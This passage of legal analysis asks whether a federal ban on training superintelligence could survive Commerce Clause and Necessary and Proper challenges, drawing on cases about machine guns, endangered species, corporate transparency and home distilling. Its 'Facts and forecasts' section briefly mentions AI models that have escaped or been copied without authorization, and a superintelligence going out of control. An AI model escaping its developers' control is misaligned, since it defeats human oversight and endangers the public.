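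In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out those five convictions over Judge Jane Restani's dissent. It reasoned that merely possessing a gun is not economic activity. Stewart had bought only legal parts, and nothing suggested that he would have bought a machine gun if he couldn't make one. The Supreme Court then decided *Raich* and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. In *United States v. Stewart* (2006), the panel unanimously upheld the convictions in an opinion by Judge Alex Kozinski.

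Kozinski thought federal gun law worked much like the drug schedules, since people may transfer some weapons freely, must register others, and may almost never own a new machine gun. Congress could reasonably think that homemade machine guns might "bleed into the interstate market" and affect supply and demand there.

Congress had added the machine-gun ban almost twenty years after the main federal gun statute. Kozinski thought the delay did not matter, because Congress should be able to start with light regulation and correct it as it gains experience. By the same reasoning, Congress could license the AI market now and ban some training later. Scalia was less accommodating in *Kebodeaux*, so the drafters of a later ban should say which existing rules it supports.

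Stewart's supporters also argued that a unique, hand-tooled gun could not affect the market as wheat or marijuana does. Kozinski answered that buyers care only whether a machine gun works, so a homemade one can replace a commercial one even if its design is unusual. This reasoning is a problem for Barnett's proposal to confine *Raich* to fungible goods. Businesses can tell AI models apart, but a business that wants software written will probably accept any model that writes it well.

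Kozinski read *Raich* very deferentially, as applying the same lenient test that courts use for ordinary economic laws challenged as discriminatory. Four years later, in *Comstock*, Kennedy wanted a stricter test. Alito had also taken a stricter view of the machine-gun law when he was an appeals court judge. He dissented in *United States v. Rybar* (1996) because neither Congress nor the government had offered real evidence that possessing machine guns within one state affected interstate commerce. He would probably have accepted the law if Congress had made findings or required a link to commerce in each case. Alito wrote that dissent nine years before *Raich*, but he now sits on the Supreme Court, so it is a further reason to put evidence about private training into the statute.

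The Ninth Circuit followed *Stewart* in a later case, upholding the conviction of a man who had converted a rifle into a machine gun (summarized in Willamette University, 2012).

### Images on a floppy disk

Police found disks containing child pornography in the Florida apartment where James Maxwell lived. The federal law he was convicted under covers images that have crossed a state line and images made with materials that have. Prosecutors relied only on the disks, which both sides agreed came from outside Florida. The Eleventh Circuit reversed his conviction in 2004, reasoning that the origin of a blank disk shows very little about interstate commerce. After *Raich*, the Supreme Court sent this case back to the Eleventh Circuit too.

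This time, in *United States v. Maxwell* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction. Judge Gerald Tjoflat said that much of *Raich* could serve as the opinion if one replaced marijuana with child pornography. He relied expressly on the Necessary and Proper Clause.

This scheme covered one kind of product, while federal drug law covers five classes of drugs, but Tjoflat thought the scheme was comprehensive enough because Congress had regulated an entire market, from production and advertising to sale and possession. He found nothing in *Raich* to suggest that a law about marijuana alone would have failed. His reasoning would help defend a statute that deals only with AI models and the hardware used to make them.

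The law also did not cover images made entirely with local materials. One could argue that if Congress could tolerate that gap, it did not need to reach Maxwell. Tjoflat replied that courts should not penalize Congress for stopping short, because that would push it to regulate as much as it can. He added that the gap made almost no difference, because hardly anyone could make such an image without some material from another state. A compute threshold also leaves a gap. Tjoflat's first point would help the government defend it, but his second would not, because small training runs are extremely common.

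In 2004 the court objected that most of Congress's findings showed only that the images harmed children. In 2006 it accepted the same findings, because Congress could rationally believe that existing images increased demand for new ones. A sympathetic court might likewise find a market argument in the safety findings supporting a training ban.

### Species that live in one state

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to "take" a protected animal without permission. Taking an animal includes killing or trapping it, and can include damaging its habitat. In 1983 two brothers named Purcell bought an interest in 216 acres near Austin, Texas, where they and their partners hoped to build houses, offices and a shopping center with a Wal-Mart. Caves on the land contained six protected species of spiders, beetles and their relatives. The species lived in only two counties, and none grew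 longer than 8 millimeters. The government denied the owners permits, and they sued.

The trial judge ruled for the government, partly because a Wal-Mart has an obvious connection to interstate commerce. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reached the same result but rejected that reason. In *GDF Realty Investments, Ltd. v. Norton* (2003), Judge Rhesa Barksdale explained that Congress was regulating harm to the cave species, not directly regulating construction. He added that if a person's other business could supply the link to commerce, even the gun law in *Lopez* would be valid when the person carrying the gun near a school was a major gun dealer. By this reasoning, the government could not defend a training ban just by showing that the firm training the AI was a business.

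Within a week the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the same act on nearly the opposite theory in *Rancho Viejo v. Norton*, a case about a toad. Mathews contrasts the two decisions in *Turning the Endangered Species Act Inside Out?*. The Washington court treated the planned housing development as the activity Congress was regulating. John Roberts, then a judge on that court, wanted the full court to rehear the case. He doubted that, on that theory, protecting a "hapless toad" that never left California could count as regulating interstate commerce, though he thought there might be better grounds for upholding the act.

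Nobody traded in the cave species, and the government's main evidence of their economic importance was that a few scientists had traveled to study them and published articles. Barksdale thought that was far too little, but he upheld the ban as part of a larger scheme. He asked whether the scheme was directed at economic activity and whether the local rule was essential to it. He thought the act was economic because Congress had worried about losing genetic material that might prove valuable, and because most harm to protected species comes from economic development. He thought the rule was essential because species depend on one another, so exempting them one at a time could eventually undo the whole scheme. Judge James Dennis added in a concurrence that the rule was necessary and proper to the scheme, so the court did not need to add up the commercial value of every protected insect.

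When the Fifth Circuit (2004) refused to rehear the case, Judge Edith Jones and several colleagues dissented. They agreed with Barksdale about the Wal-Mart but thought his argument from the interdependence of species had no limit. That criticism has some force, since he cited no evidence that losing these species would affect any species that people trade. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a week after it decided *Raich*.

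The question came up again after *Raich* in a case about the Utah prairie dog. The animal lives only in Utah, and about 70 percent of its population is on land that the federal government does not own. A group of more than 200 property owners and others complained that federal rules prevented them from building homes and kept a local government from protecting its airport and cemetery from the animals. A trial judge ruled for them in 2014, reasoning that protecting this one species was not essential to the Endangered Species Act's economic scheme.

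The Tenth Circuit reversed. In *People for Ethical Treatment v. U.S. Fish & Wildlife*, Judge Jerome Holmes (2017) asked whether Congress could protect species effectively if it could not cover any that lived in only one state, not whether the act could survive without protecting the prairie dog. Single-state species made up about 68 percent of the protected species, so excluding them would leave a "gaping hole" in the act. He upheld the rule under the Commerce Clause and did not decide the Necessary and Proper question separately. Certpool's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Property Owners* (2018) records that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

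### How economic, and how essential

The appeals courts differ over what makes the larger scheme economic. Barksdale required the scheme to be directed at economic activity, and Tjoflat looked for a scheme that regulated an interstate market. The property owners in Utah argued that *Raich* protected only schemes that regulate a market. Holmes disagreed and followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that required only a substantial relation between the scheme and commerce. He found that relation partly because economic growth had driven species to extinction and the illegal wildlife trade was worth $5 billion to $8 billion a year.

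A licensing or supply-chain scheme for AI should pass any of these versions. A statute that mostly recited the dangers of superintelligence would be more likely to be upheld under Holmes's version than under the other two.

A bare ban would do badly under all of them, and Congress could not fix that by putting the ban in a large bill. Holmes noted that the school-zone gun law had been part of a long crime act that also dealt with money laundering and child abuse. The Supreme Court had still treated it as a separate statute, because those subjects did not form one regulatory scheme. Congress often puts technology measures in its annual defense bill, but unrelated provisions in that bill would not help support a training ban.

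Holmes gave another example from his own court, *United States v. Patton* (2006), which concerned a law that bars violent felons from possessing body armor. The Tenth Circuit did not consider the law part of a comprehensive regulation of the body armor market. It upheld Patton's conviction only because Supreme Court precedent seemed to let Congress ban possession of an item that had once crossed a state line. A bare ban on training with imported chips could perhaps survive in the same way, but Congress would then be relying on the weaker link to commerce described earlier.

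Courts that find a valid scheme have been less strict about whether the local rule is essential to it. None of the four decisions required proof that the scheme would fail without the rule. Kozinski, Tjoflat and Holmes asked only whether Congress could rationally think the rule was needed, and Barksdale relied on general claims about ecosystems. If judges treated AI the same way, the government's arguments about distillation and copied weights would probably be enough.

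### Why courts rarely make exceptions

Stewart and Maxwell brought as-applied challenges, claims that a law is invalid only for the challenger's own conduct. The student who carried a gun to school in *Lopez* brought a facial challenge, a claim that the law is invalid altogether. The *Raich* majority called this difference "pivotal". The patients in *Raich* wanted only an exemption, and the Court held that judges could not remove individual cases from a class of activity that Congress may regulate.

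That rule is older than *Raich*. In *Perez v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a local loan shark without asking whether his own loans had affected interstate commerce. The Court found it enough that loan sharking as a class affected that commerce.

Almost any activity can look harmless to a national market if a court considers a small enough piece of it, such as one farmer's wheat. If each person could win an exemption by showing that their piece was small, Congress could regulate very little that happens within a state. Even the Utah property owners conceded the risk of "death by a thousand cuts" if courts removed one challenger's activity at a time.

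Tjoflat thought *Raich* left some doubt about whether an as-applied challenge to a valid scheme could ever succeed. He quoted Barnett's reply that the Supreme Court had rejected several such challenges without ever saying they were unavailable. Tjoflat left the question open but expected successful challenges to be "the rare exception".

If a lab challenged a training ban only as applied to its in-house run, a court following these decisions would consider private training runs above the threshold in general, however careful that lab was. Kozinski considered all homemade machine guns made within a state, not just Stewart's, and Holmes considered all one-state species.

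The lab could propose a smaller class, such as private training runs by firms that admit federal inspectors. That resembles the exemption for patients under state supervision that the Court refused in *Raich*. The lab's best answer is that very few companies can afford the largest training runs, so its class would be tiny and exempting it would not lead to many more exemptions. None of these four decisions involved so small a group, and a judge already uneasy about the ban might find this persuasive. But the risk of even one leak would still give Congress a reason to refuse the exemption.

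A facial challenge is difficult for a different reason. Under *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the challenger must show that no set of circumstances exists in which the law would be valid, and a training ban attached to market rules would almost certainly be valid as applied to a firm that trains models to sell. But the Supreme Court did not apply that test strictly in *Lopez* or *Morrison*, so the lab could argue that the ban as written has too little to do with the market rules, whoever is training the model.

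Calling the challenge facial would not be enough. The Utah property owners argued that because they were attacking a whole regulation, the court should consider the prairie dog rule by itself. Holmes rejected this argument because the rule was one use of a broader power to protect threatened species. The lab's argument would be more plausible if Congress put noncommercial training in a separate section with its own penalties than if a single section covered every run above the threshold.

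### The Corporate Transparency Act

More recent litigation shows that the government may not need the larger-scheme argument if a court describes the regulated activity broadly enough. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, requires many companies to tell the Treasury Department who really owns or controls them. An Alabama trial judge struck it down in 2024 because it regulated the "non-commercial act of incorporation", according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit Upholds Corporate Transparency Act*.

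The Eleventh Circuit reversed on December 16, 2025. It held that the Corporate Transparency Act, "by effectively prohibiting anonymous business dealings," regulated economic activities with a substantial combined effect on interstate commerce, according to JURIST's *US appellate court finds corporate transparency law constitutional*. The law firm Cranfill Sumner's analysis, *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled*, points out that the court rejected facial challenges and looked at how companies operate after they are formed.

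A government lawyer could say that a training ban similarly regulates how AI companies run their businesses. That argument would be especially useful against a firm training a model for its own use. A challenger could reply, drawing on Barksdale's opinion about the cave species, that the transparency act imposes a duty on companies as companies, while a training ban forbids a computation no matter who performs it. The decision on the transparency act therefore supports the registration and reporting rules around a ban more firmly than the ban itself.

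In a separate case, a trial judge in Texas blocked the act in December 2024. The Supreme Court put that order on hold on January 23, 2025, according to Texas Top Cop Shop's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* (2026). Two months later, the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting. The challengers in both cases still wanted the Supreme Court to rule on the act, and the docket in the Supreme Court's *National Small Business United v. Bessent* (2026) lists a supporting brief from West Virginia and 24 other states. The government argued that the exemption might have left nothing to decide, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*.

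On October 5, 2026, the Court refused to hear either case, as MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026) reported. The Eleventh Circuit's decision therefore stands, but the refusal is not a ruling that the decision was right. The new exemption gave the justices an ordinary reason not to take that case.

### Licensed marijuana businesses

*Canna Provisions v. Bondi* (2025) was the most direct recent test of *Raich* itself. State-licensed marijuana businesses in Massachusetts, whose products the state tracked from seed to sale, sued to stop the federal government from enforcing the Controlled Substances Act against their activities within the state. They argued that *Raich* had depended on a federal effort to eliminate the marijuana market, and that Congress had since abandoned that effort. Since 2014, Congress has barred the Department of Justice from spending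 money to interfere with state medical marijuana programs.

The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, ruled against the businesses in May 2025. It reasoned that the spending restriction protected only medical marijuana, whereas these businesses also served recreational users, and that Congress had left the federal ban on recreational marijuana in place. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025.

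Justice Thomas had been more receptive to the businesses' argument. In 2021, when the Court declined to hear a tax dispute involving a Colorado marijuana dispensary, he wrote that federal policy had become so contradictory that a ban on local marijuana might no longer be necessary or proper. No other justice joined him. His point could still matter for AI if Congress passed a strict training ban and then let favored companies ignore it, because the government would have a harder time arguing that its market rules depended on having no exceptions.

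*Canna Provisions* weakens the argument of a lab that relies on being carefully supervised, because the marijuana businesses lost even though the state already supervised them closely. But those businesses openly sold a product. The firm in the in-house run sells nothing, so it could argue that the First Circuit had an easier case.

### The closest precedent

*Stewart* is probably the closest match for a training ban within a licensing scheme. The defendant had built machine guns for himself from lawful parts, much as a lab might train a model on lawfully purchased chips. Congress regulated the wider gun market, allowed people to trade less dangerous guns, and banned most private possession of the worst ones. The court did not require proof that he meant to sell his guns.

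*Maxwell* is closer in one important respect, because digital images and model weights are both files that people can easily copy and send anywhere. It is also a better precedent for a statute that aims to eliminate a market entirely. But Congress could point to an existing multimillion-dollar industry in illegal images, and Kozinski described the market for machine guns as established and lucrative. To use either case, the government would again have to treat superintelligence as part of the existing market for advanced AI models.

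Machine guns and illegal images also have few lawful uses, whereas companies train models to design drugs, write software and do many other things. Under *Raich*, how much weight those uses deserve is mainly a question for Congress, because the Court upheld the marijuana ban even though the patients had strong evidence that the drug helped them. The uses could still affect whether a judge considers a training ban proper, since such a ban, unlike the machine-gun law, could be described as a federal power over research.

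The outcome may also depend on where a case is heard. *Stewart* binds federal trial judges in California, where most leading American AI developers have their headquarters. If a firm had a data center in Austin, which is in the Fifth Circuit, the government could cite *GDF Realty* to support the larger-scheme argument but could not rely merely on the firm's other business. The Supreme Court could reject either decision.

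## What will the home-distilling case decide?

*Department of Justice v. McNutt* (No. 26-204) is about whether Congress may forbid people to distill liquor at home because home stills make a federal tax harder to collect. The Supreme Court agreed to hear it on October 19, 2026. The government argues that Congress may forbid private production that could weaken a valid federal scheme, which is much like the argument for banning the in-house run. But the scheme in *McNutt* is a tax, and the government no longer relies on the commerce power, so the decision could change little in the law on training bans.

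### A tax that people did not pay

The First Congress taxed distilled spirits to help pay Revolutionary War debts. Many farmers who made their own whiskey refused to pay, and in 1794 resistance in western Pennsylvania became the armed Whiskey Rebellion. Congress raised, lowered, repealed and revived the tax over the following decades, and people kept evading it. In 1866 the Treasury Secretary reported great "numbers of small stills" in the attics and cellars of large cities. The next year a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of the country's spirits escaped the tax.

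Congress responded in 1868 with a law of 109 sections, one of which made it a crime to use a still in a dwelling house or in a shed, yard or enclosure connected with one. Lawyers usually date the ban from that law, but the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for Supreme Court review, traces the rule about dwelling houses to an act of July 1866.

Most of the liquor tax system survives. The tax is generally $13.50 on each gallon of 100-proof liquor, which is half alcohol, and it attaches as soon as the spirit exists. A distiller must register the still, get a permit and put up a sign outside. Treasury officers can demand keys and may enter at any hour. Congress also forbids stills on boats, in breweries and in shops that sell liquor. Anyone who distills in a forbidden place risks five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

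### Two lawsuits

Scott McNutt legally distills fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house, and he wants to distill spirits to drink. In 2014 the federal bureau that collects liquor taxes believed he had bought a still and sent him a letter warning that he might be breaking the law. He sued in December 2023 with three other hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association, which had more than 1,300 members. McNutt said his experiments might someday inspire a business, and the firm in the in-house run could say the same of its own.

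A federal trial judge in Texas ruled for McNutt and the association in July 2024. The Fifth Circuit agreed on April 10, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Edith Jones, who had earlier objected to protecting the Texas cave species as part of a larger scheme.

Eleven days later the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban against a challenge from John Ream, an Ohio brewer who wants to make small amounts of whiskey at home. Judge Raymond Kethledge wrote the opinion, and Judge Mathis dissented only because he thought Ream faced no real threat of prosecution. The most recent conviction Ream could find under the ban was more than 50 years old.

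### Whether the ban helps to collect the tax

Both appeals courts agreed that the taxing power cannot support the home-distilling ban by itself, because it allows Congress only to demand money. The government therefore needs the Necessary and Proper Clause.

In *McNutt v. US Department of Justice*, Jones reasoned that the home-distilling ban does not help collect the tax, because it prevents people from making the spirits that would be taxed. She called it an "anti-revenue provision". By contrast, rules about permits, labels and bottling let distillers make spirits and help officials measure and tax them.

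In *Ream v. U.S. Dep't of the Treasury*, Judge Kethledge (2026) conceded that the home-distilling ban might reduce revenue if one considered only its direct effect. But he wrote that Congress "can take account of causal chains longer than that". People who cannot distill at home will buy more liquor from distilleries, which pay the tax. Congress could also expect most home distillers not to pay it, so the ban moves drinkers from untaxed liquor to taxed liquor.

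The Department of Justice adds that Jones's reasoning would invalidate almost any condition on a taxed activity. Requiring people to register their stills, for example, also costs the government revenue, because some would rather give up distilling than register. This is a good reply. Whether the ban raises or lowers revenue overall is a factual question, and Jones cited no evidence that the ban lowers it.

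She was more persuasive about the alternatives. Without the ban, home distillers would need the same permits as other distillers and face the same penalties for cheating. She also thought officials could investigate home distilling much more easily now than in the nineteenth century. Kethledge answered that Ream had not offered to give the Treasury a key to his house or to hang a sign outside. Homes are harder to search than distilleries, legally and practically.

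That answer would not help much with AI training, because a data center is not a home, and the firm doing the in-house run might willingly let inspectors in. The government would have to argue instead that inspectors would still learn too little once inside.

### The lighting-oil case

Jones also relied on *United States v. Dewitt*, the lighting-oil case from the Supreme Court's 1869 term that Thomas cited in *Raich*. Congress had banned the sale of lamp oil mixed with naphtha. The government argued that the ban supported a tax on other lamp oils, because customers who could not buy the mixture would buy a taxed oil instead. The Court found this connection "too remote and too uncertain". It held that the ban was a police regulation, which Congress had no power to impose within a state.

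Kethledge's argument about drinkers switching to taxed liquor looks rather similar, and his opinion does not mention *Dewitt*. The government argues that *Dewitt* is different because Congress had not taxed the banned oil, while it does tax whiskey. The Court in *Dewitt* drew much the same distinction when it contrasted the oil ban with federal liquor rules, which were "restricted to the very articles which are the subject of taxation".

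Jones quoted that passage too, but she read it to mean that the government must actually be taxing the thing it regulates, and home whiskey bears no tax because nobody may make it. The government's reading seems more natural, because the tax would be due on home whiskey as soon as it existed. The ban on home stills was also already part of the liquor rules when the Court decided *Dewitt*, though the Court did not single it out.

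For a training ban, the comparison depends on what the rest of the statute regulates. Suppose Congress licensed ordinary AI models and banned training superintelligence, on the theory that licensed developers would then sell more. That would be very close to *Dewitt*, because Congress would be banning one product to help the trade in another. If Congress also banned the sale of the models it forbade people to train, both rules would concern the same product. The government in *Dewitt* also invoked the commerce power unsuccessfully, but that part of the case matters less now that the Court lets Congress regulate many sales within a state.

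### How closely a court should look

The two opinions also differ over the standard. Kethledge took his from *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902), in which the Court upheld a federal law against putting prize coupons in packages of tobacco. Under *Felsenheld*, Congress may adopt any rule for making and handling taxed goods that is "not in itself unreasonable". Jones thought the case concerned only rules for measuring and protecting goods already made.

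She also refused to read *Comstock* as adopting a rational-basis test. Her court asked whether the ban was "plainly adapted" to collecting the tax and had a "real or substantial relation" to it. The second phrase comes from *James Everard's Breweries v. Day*, the medicinal-beer case, which the government won.

The Department of Justice tells the Supreme Court that a law need only be rationally related to a legitimate end, or "at most" plainly adapted to it. That argument would let the justices rule for the government without choosing between the two standards. For a training ban, the choice of standard could matter more than which side wins, because a court could easily call it rational to predict that private models will reach the market, but would find it harder to call that connection plain.

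### Where the power would stop

Jones feared that the government's theory would let Congress criminalize home businesses or remote work because people can hide taxable activity at home. She concluded that such an unlimited power would amount to a police power, and that the ban was therefore improper as well as unnecessary.

Ream's lawyers gave Kethledge a similar example, in which Congress imposes a tiny tax on bread and then bans home baking on the theory that home bakers would not pay it. Kethledge replied that this was only a theory. He wrote that whether a law is plainly adapted to its end is an empirical judgment, so the facts of each case limit how far its ruling can justify other laws. Congress had seen people evade the liquor tax since the founding, and he considered alcohol "sui generis, or very close to it".

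That does limit Congress, but it gives Congress little guidance about what else it may ban. The limit would also be awkward for supporters of a training ban. They can easily argue that advanced AI is unique, but mostly because of what it might do, while Kethledge thought alcohol was unique because of what people had already done to avoid federal rules about it.

### The question before the Supreme Court

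The justices will decide whether the ban on distilling in particular places, including homes and the sheds and yards connected with them, is "necessary and proper for carrying into execution" Congress's power to tax. Their decision to hear the case is weak evidence of who will win, because the Court usually reviews rulings that strike down federal statutes, and two appeals courts disagree here.

On November 25 the Supreme Court gave the hobbyists until January 13, 2027 to file their main brief, according to the docket in *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026). The Court's rules normally give the side that asked for review 45 days after the grant to file its main brief, which would have made the government's due on December 3. Neither side had filed its main brief by November 29, and the docket did not yet show an argument date. On this schedule the Court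 would ordinarily hear the case in early 2027 and decide it by early July.

The commerce power is not part of the question. The government defended the ban as a regulation of commerce in the Texas trial court and lost. It did not repeat the argument in the Fifth Circuit, which therefore treated it as forfeited. In the other case, the Buckeye Institute's *Supplemental Brief in Ream v. U.S. Department of Treasury* (2026), filed in January on Ream's behalf, was still responding to the commerce argument.

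In *Ream Cert Petition*, Ream (2026) asks the Supreme Court to go much further and overrule *Raich*, or at least to make clear that the commerce power does not reach "local, noncommercial conduct" and that judges must review its use seriously. Eleven outside briefs followed, including one from Barnett and one in which the State of Ohio (2026) and 14 other states supported Ream.

The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, opposed the request. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* stated that the government "is no longer advancing" the commerce theory and that no appeals court had ruled on it. It asked the Court to take *McNutt* and hold Ream's petition until that case is decided. The government may also have wanted to avoid giving the justices a chance to reconsider *Raich*, on which much federal drug enforcement depends.

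The Court seems to be doing what the government asked. The docket in the Supreme Court's *John Ream, Petitioner v. Department of the Treasury, et al* (2026), No. 26-93, showed no grant or denial as of November 26. The last entry listed the petition for the justices' conference of October 16, three days before they granted review in *McNutt*. The same lawyer leads both challenges, so the hobbyists' brief may well criticize *Raich*. But the Court rarely decides a question it has not agreed to hear.

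### The trial judge on commerce

The Texas trial judge's ruling in *Hobby Distillers Association v. Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau* (2024) is therefore the only one on whether the commerce power supports the home-still ban. The Department of Justice reprints it with its petition. Other judges do not have to follow it, but an AI company challenging a training ban would cite it.

The judge assumed that home distilling, taken as a whole, affects interstate commerce, and asked whether the ban served a comprehensive regulation of the liquor market. The Federal Alcohol Administration Act requires businesses to have permits, controls bulk sales and bottling, forbids unfair competition and requires health warnings. The judge admitted that it covers "just about every facet" of the interstate market but did not consider it comprehensive enough. It does not limit how much liquor a distillery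 may make, as the wheat program in *Wickard* did for farmers' wheat. It also does not try to promote or eliminate a national market, as the drug laws in *Raich* did.

This is stricter than the appeals court decisions on machine guns and illegal images, which did not require Congress to control quantities. But it makes some sense, because a hobbyist who drinks his own whiskey does little to undermine rules about labels and fair competition.

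By this standard, Congress would have a stronger case for a severe AI statute than for a mild one. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat like the alcohol act, since it mainly requires companies to plan, disclose and submit to audits. H.R. 10538 would eliminate one kind of AI and determine who may build other advanced systems, so it is closer to the drug laws.

The judge also held that even if the alcohol act was comprehensive enough, the ban was not necessary. This part of the ruling is weaker. The judge compared the ban to the gun law in *Lopez* and objected that nothing in the ban's text mentioned interstate commerce. But under the larger-scheme argument, a local rule does not need its own link to commerce if it protects a valid regulation, and the judge did not seriously consider whether home distilling could undercut the alcohol act. The opinion did suggest that Congress could have supplied the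 link by banning home stills with parts that had crossed a state line, or stills that the owner meant to use for interstate sales. The first approach would be easy to adapt to imported chips.

Another remark, in the ruling's tax section, could help the drafters of a supply-chain scheme. In 1867 the House committee recommended taxing each distillery according to its capacity. The judge thought that if Congress had done so, restrictions on where people keep stills would "likely be fair game", because the still itself would then determine the tax. Jones also mentioned the capacity tax as an option. By similar reasoning, Congress would have firmer authority over what happens on an AI chip if it regulated the chips themselves and not only the models they produce.

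### From taxing to commerce

Jones objected mainly that Congress may not forbid an activity in order to tax it. This objection mostly doesn't apply when Congress uses the commerce power, because *Champion v. Ames* established that regulating a trade can mean prohibiting it. Although a ban on home whiskey may defeat the purpose of a whiskey tax, a ban on training superintelligence would not defeat the purpose of a law against selling it.

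The objection has more force where Congress wants a supervised trade to continue, as H.R. 10538 does for advanced models below the level of superintelligence. A firm that wanted to train such a model for its own use could argue, as the hobbyists do, that it would obey the rules if the government would license it. This argument would be especially strong during the bill's pause, when nobody could get a charter. The government could not answer that a license is useless, because its own scheme would depend on licenses, but it could answer that Congress may decide how much of a trade to allow, as it did when it limited the wheat crop in *Wickard*.

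The rest of Jones's opinion would apply more easily to a ban on AI training. She demanded a limit on the government's theory and concluded that a ban without a plain connection to a granted power invades the states' police power. Neither point has much to do with taxes. The trial judge also quoted Roberts's objection in *NFIB* to regulation based on "prophesied future activity", which was originally about commerce.

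Jones wrote that Congress cannot prohibit local activity just because it might produce things that are hard to tax. Extending that reasoning to things that are hard to keep off the market would contradict *Raich*, where the Court let Congress forbid homegrown marijuana partly for that reason. A lower court could not extend her reasoning that way while *Raich* stands, but the Supreme Court could.

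### Facts and forecasts

Kethledge upheld the ban because Congress's judgment "rested on facts, not speculation". Opponents of a training ban would probably quote that phrase often, since such a ban would rest partly on a forecast, but the phrase suggests a stricter standard than his opinion sets.

The evidence that Americans evaded the liquor tax was strong, but much less of it concerned home stills. Kethledge wrote that home-distilled spirits were "by all appearances" no exception, and that the ban had passed without "a murmur of debate". His best illustration came from James Garfield, the future president, who told the House that distillers hid small stills among the machinery of large breweries. Kethledge inferred that the problem must be worse in people's homes. The government's petition adds a witness who described a still in the cellar of a house. Neither Kethledge nor the petition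 counts the home stills or estimates how much tax their owners avoided.

Kethledge therefore accepted solid facts about a general problem and a common-sense inference that this ban would help. Congress could try to do the same with AI by documenting the copying, escapes and unauthorized access that have already happened, and then inferring that private training would undercut a ban on sales. Kethledge's opinion leaves room for such an inference.

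The harder problem is that the distillers of the 1860s were evading an existing tax. Congress had been trying to collect it for years, so it could estimate how much revenue it was losing. Congress has not yet banned the sale of advanced AI models, so nobody has had a chance to break such a ban. A lab would argue that the government was guessing how people would respond to an untried rule.

Supporters of a ban would reply that the government could survive losing most of its liquor tax, but that one out-of-control superintelligence might kill everyone. They would add that if courts required proof of that danger first, Congress would act too late. This is a powerful argument for acting early, but it does not answer the legal question. Under the larger-scheme argument, Congress needs evidence that private models get around market rules, and it can collect that evidence from leaks and violations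 that kill no one.

Congress does not have to finish collecting evidence before it legislates. It first banned stills in homes in 1866, the committee reported on the frauds in 1867, and Congress passed the larger law in 1868. Kethledge counted the investigation in favor of the 1868 law. Congress could likewise use the evidence it has to pass a training ban, study how companies respond, and reenact the ban with better findings. But a judge might block the first version before it produced any evidence.

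### Possible rulings

A narrow win for the government seems most likely. The ban is very old, Congress passed it after years of fraud, and it covers a product that Congress undoubtedly may tax. The justices could uphold it for those reasons and say little about other laws. Supporters of a training ban could then cite a modern decision that lets Congress forbid private, unsold production to protect a larger scheme, even when the producers offer to comply with the rest of it. Opponents would cite the same decision and point out that AI has no comparable history. The in-house training run would be about as vulnerable as it is now, but Congress would have a stronger reason to investigate before it votes.

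The government would gain much more if the Court held that a law under the Necessary and Proper Clause need only be rationally related to a granted power. Breyer used those words in *Comstock*, but Kennedy and Alito declined to join his opinion. A clear majority for that standard would make it much easier to defend the prediction that some privately trained models will be sold or stolen. The standard would not settle whether the ban is proper, since deference on necessity did not save the insurance mandate in *NFIB*.

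If the hobbyists win, the effect on a training ban will depend on the Court's reasoning. The Court might hold only that the power to collect taxes on something does not include the power to prevent it from existing. That holding would barely weaken a training ban based on the commerce power, because Congress can prohibit commerce.

A broader ruling for the hobbyists would threaten a ban on AI training. The Court might require a close and obvious fit between means and end, as Thomas did in *Raich*, or agree with Jones that licensing makes a flat prohibition unnecessary. It might also adopt her view that a ban is improper if the reasoning behind it has no clear limit. These rules would concern the Necessary and Proper Clause itself, so they would apply whichever power Congress was carrying out.

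Lower courts would still have to follow *Raich* in cases it directly controls, but only cases about economic activity clearly fall in that group. A decision that read "necessary" more strictly would weaken Scalia's version of the larger-scheme argument first, because he derived it from that word and wrote only for himself. A ban on training models for sale would probably survive. To defend a ban on the in-house run, the government would have to rely more on the claim that a business training a valuable model is engaged in economic activity, whether or not it sells the result.

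The Court probably won't overrule *Raich* in this case. If the government wins *McNutt*, the taxing power will be enough to support the ban on home stills, and the justices won't need to decide whether the commerce power supports it too. If the hobbyists win, the Court will most likely send Ream's case back to the Sixth Circuit, where the government has already dropped the commerce argument. The justices could still take up Ream's second question, and given how many briefs were filed on his petition, someone will probably keep raising it.

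Overruling *Raich* outright would leave *Wickard* as almost the only modern precedent supporting a ban on training a model for in-house use. Ream's milder proposal, that Congress may not use the commerce power to reach local, noncommercial conduct, would do less damage to the ban. A court would then have to decide whether a company that spends huge sums training a model for its own business is acting noncommercially. The company would find that harder to argue than a man making whiskey for himself would.

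## Could the ban carry out a different federal power?

A training ban does not have to rest on the commerce power, because the Necessary and Proper Clause applies to every federal power. If the ban carried out a treaty or helped defend the country, the government might not need to show that the in-house run would disrupt a market. The taxing power, at issue in *McNutt*, offers little support for a bill that forbids training instead of taxing it. More promising are the powers over treaties, war and defense, and foreign commerce, and the government's power to protect itself.

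### The bird treaty

In 1913 Congress passed a law regulating the killing of migratory birds. Two federal trial courts held the law invalid, accepting arguments that each state owned the wild birds within its borders. The United States then made a treaty with Great Britain to protect birds that migrated between the United States and Canada. The treaty described the birds as valuable, both as food and because they ate insects, and as in danger of extermination. Congress passed a new law in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing it.

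In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the warden, with two justices dissenting. Justice Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute" as a necessary and proper means of carrying out the treaty. He did not decide whether the trial courts had been right about the 1913 law, because Congress had passed that law without a treaty. He thought there might be matters of "the sharpest exigency for the national well being" that an ordinary act of Congress could not deal with but a treaty followed by an act could.

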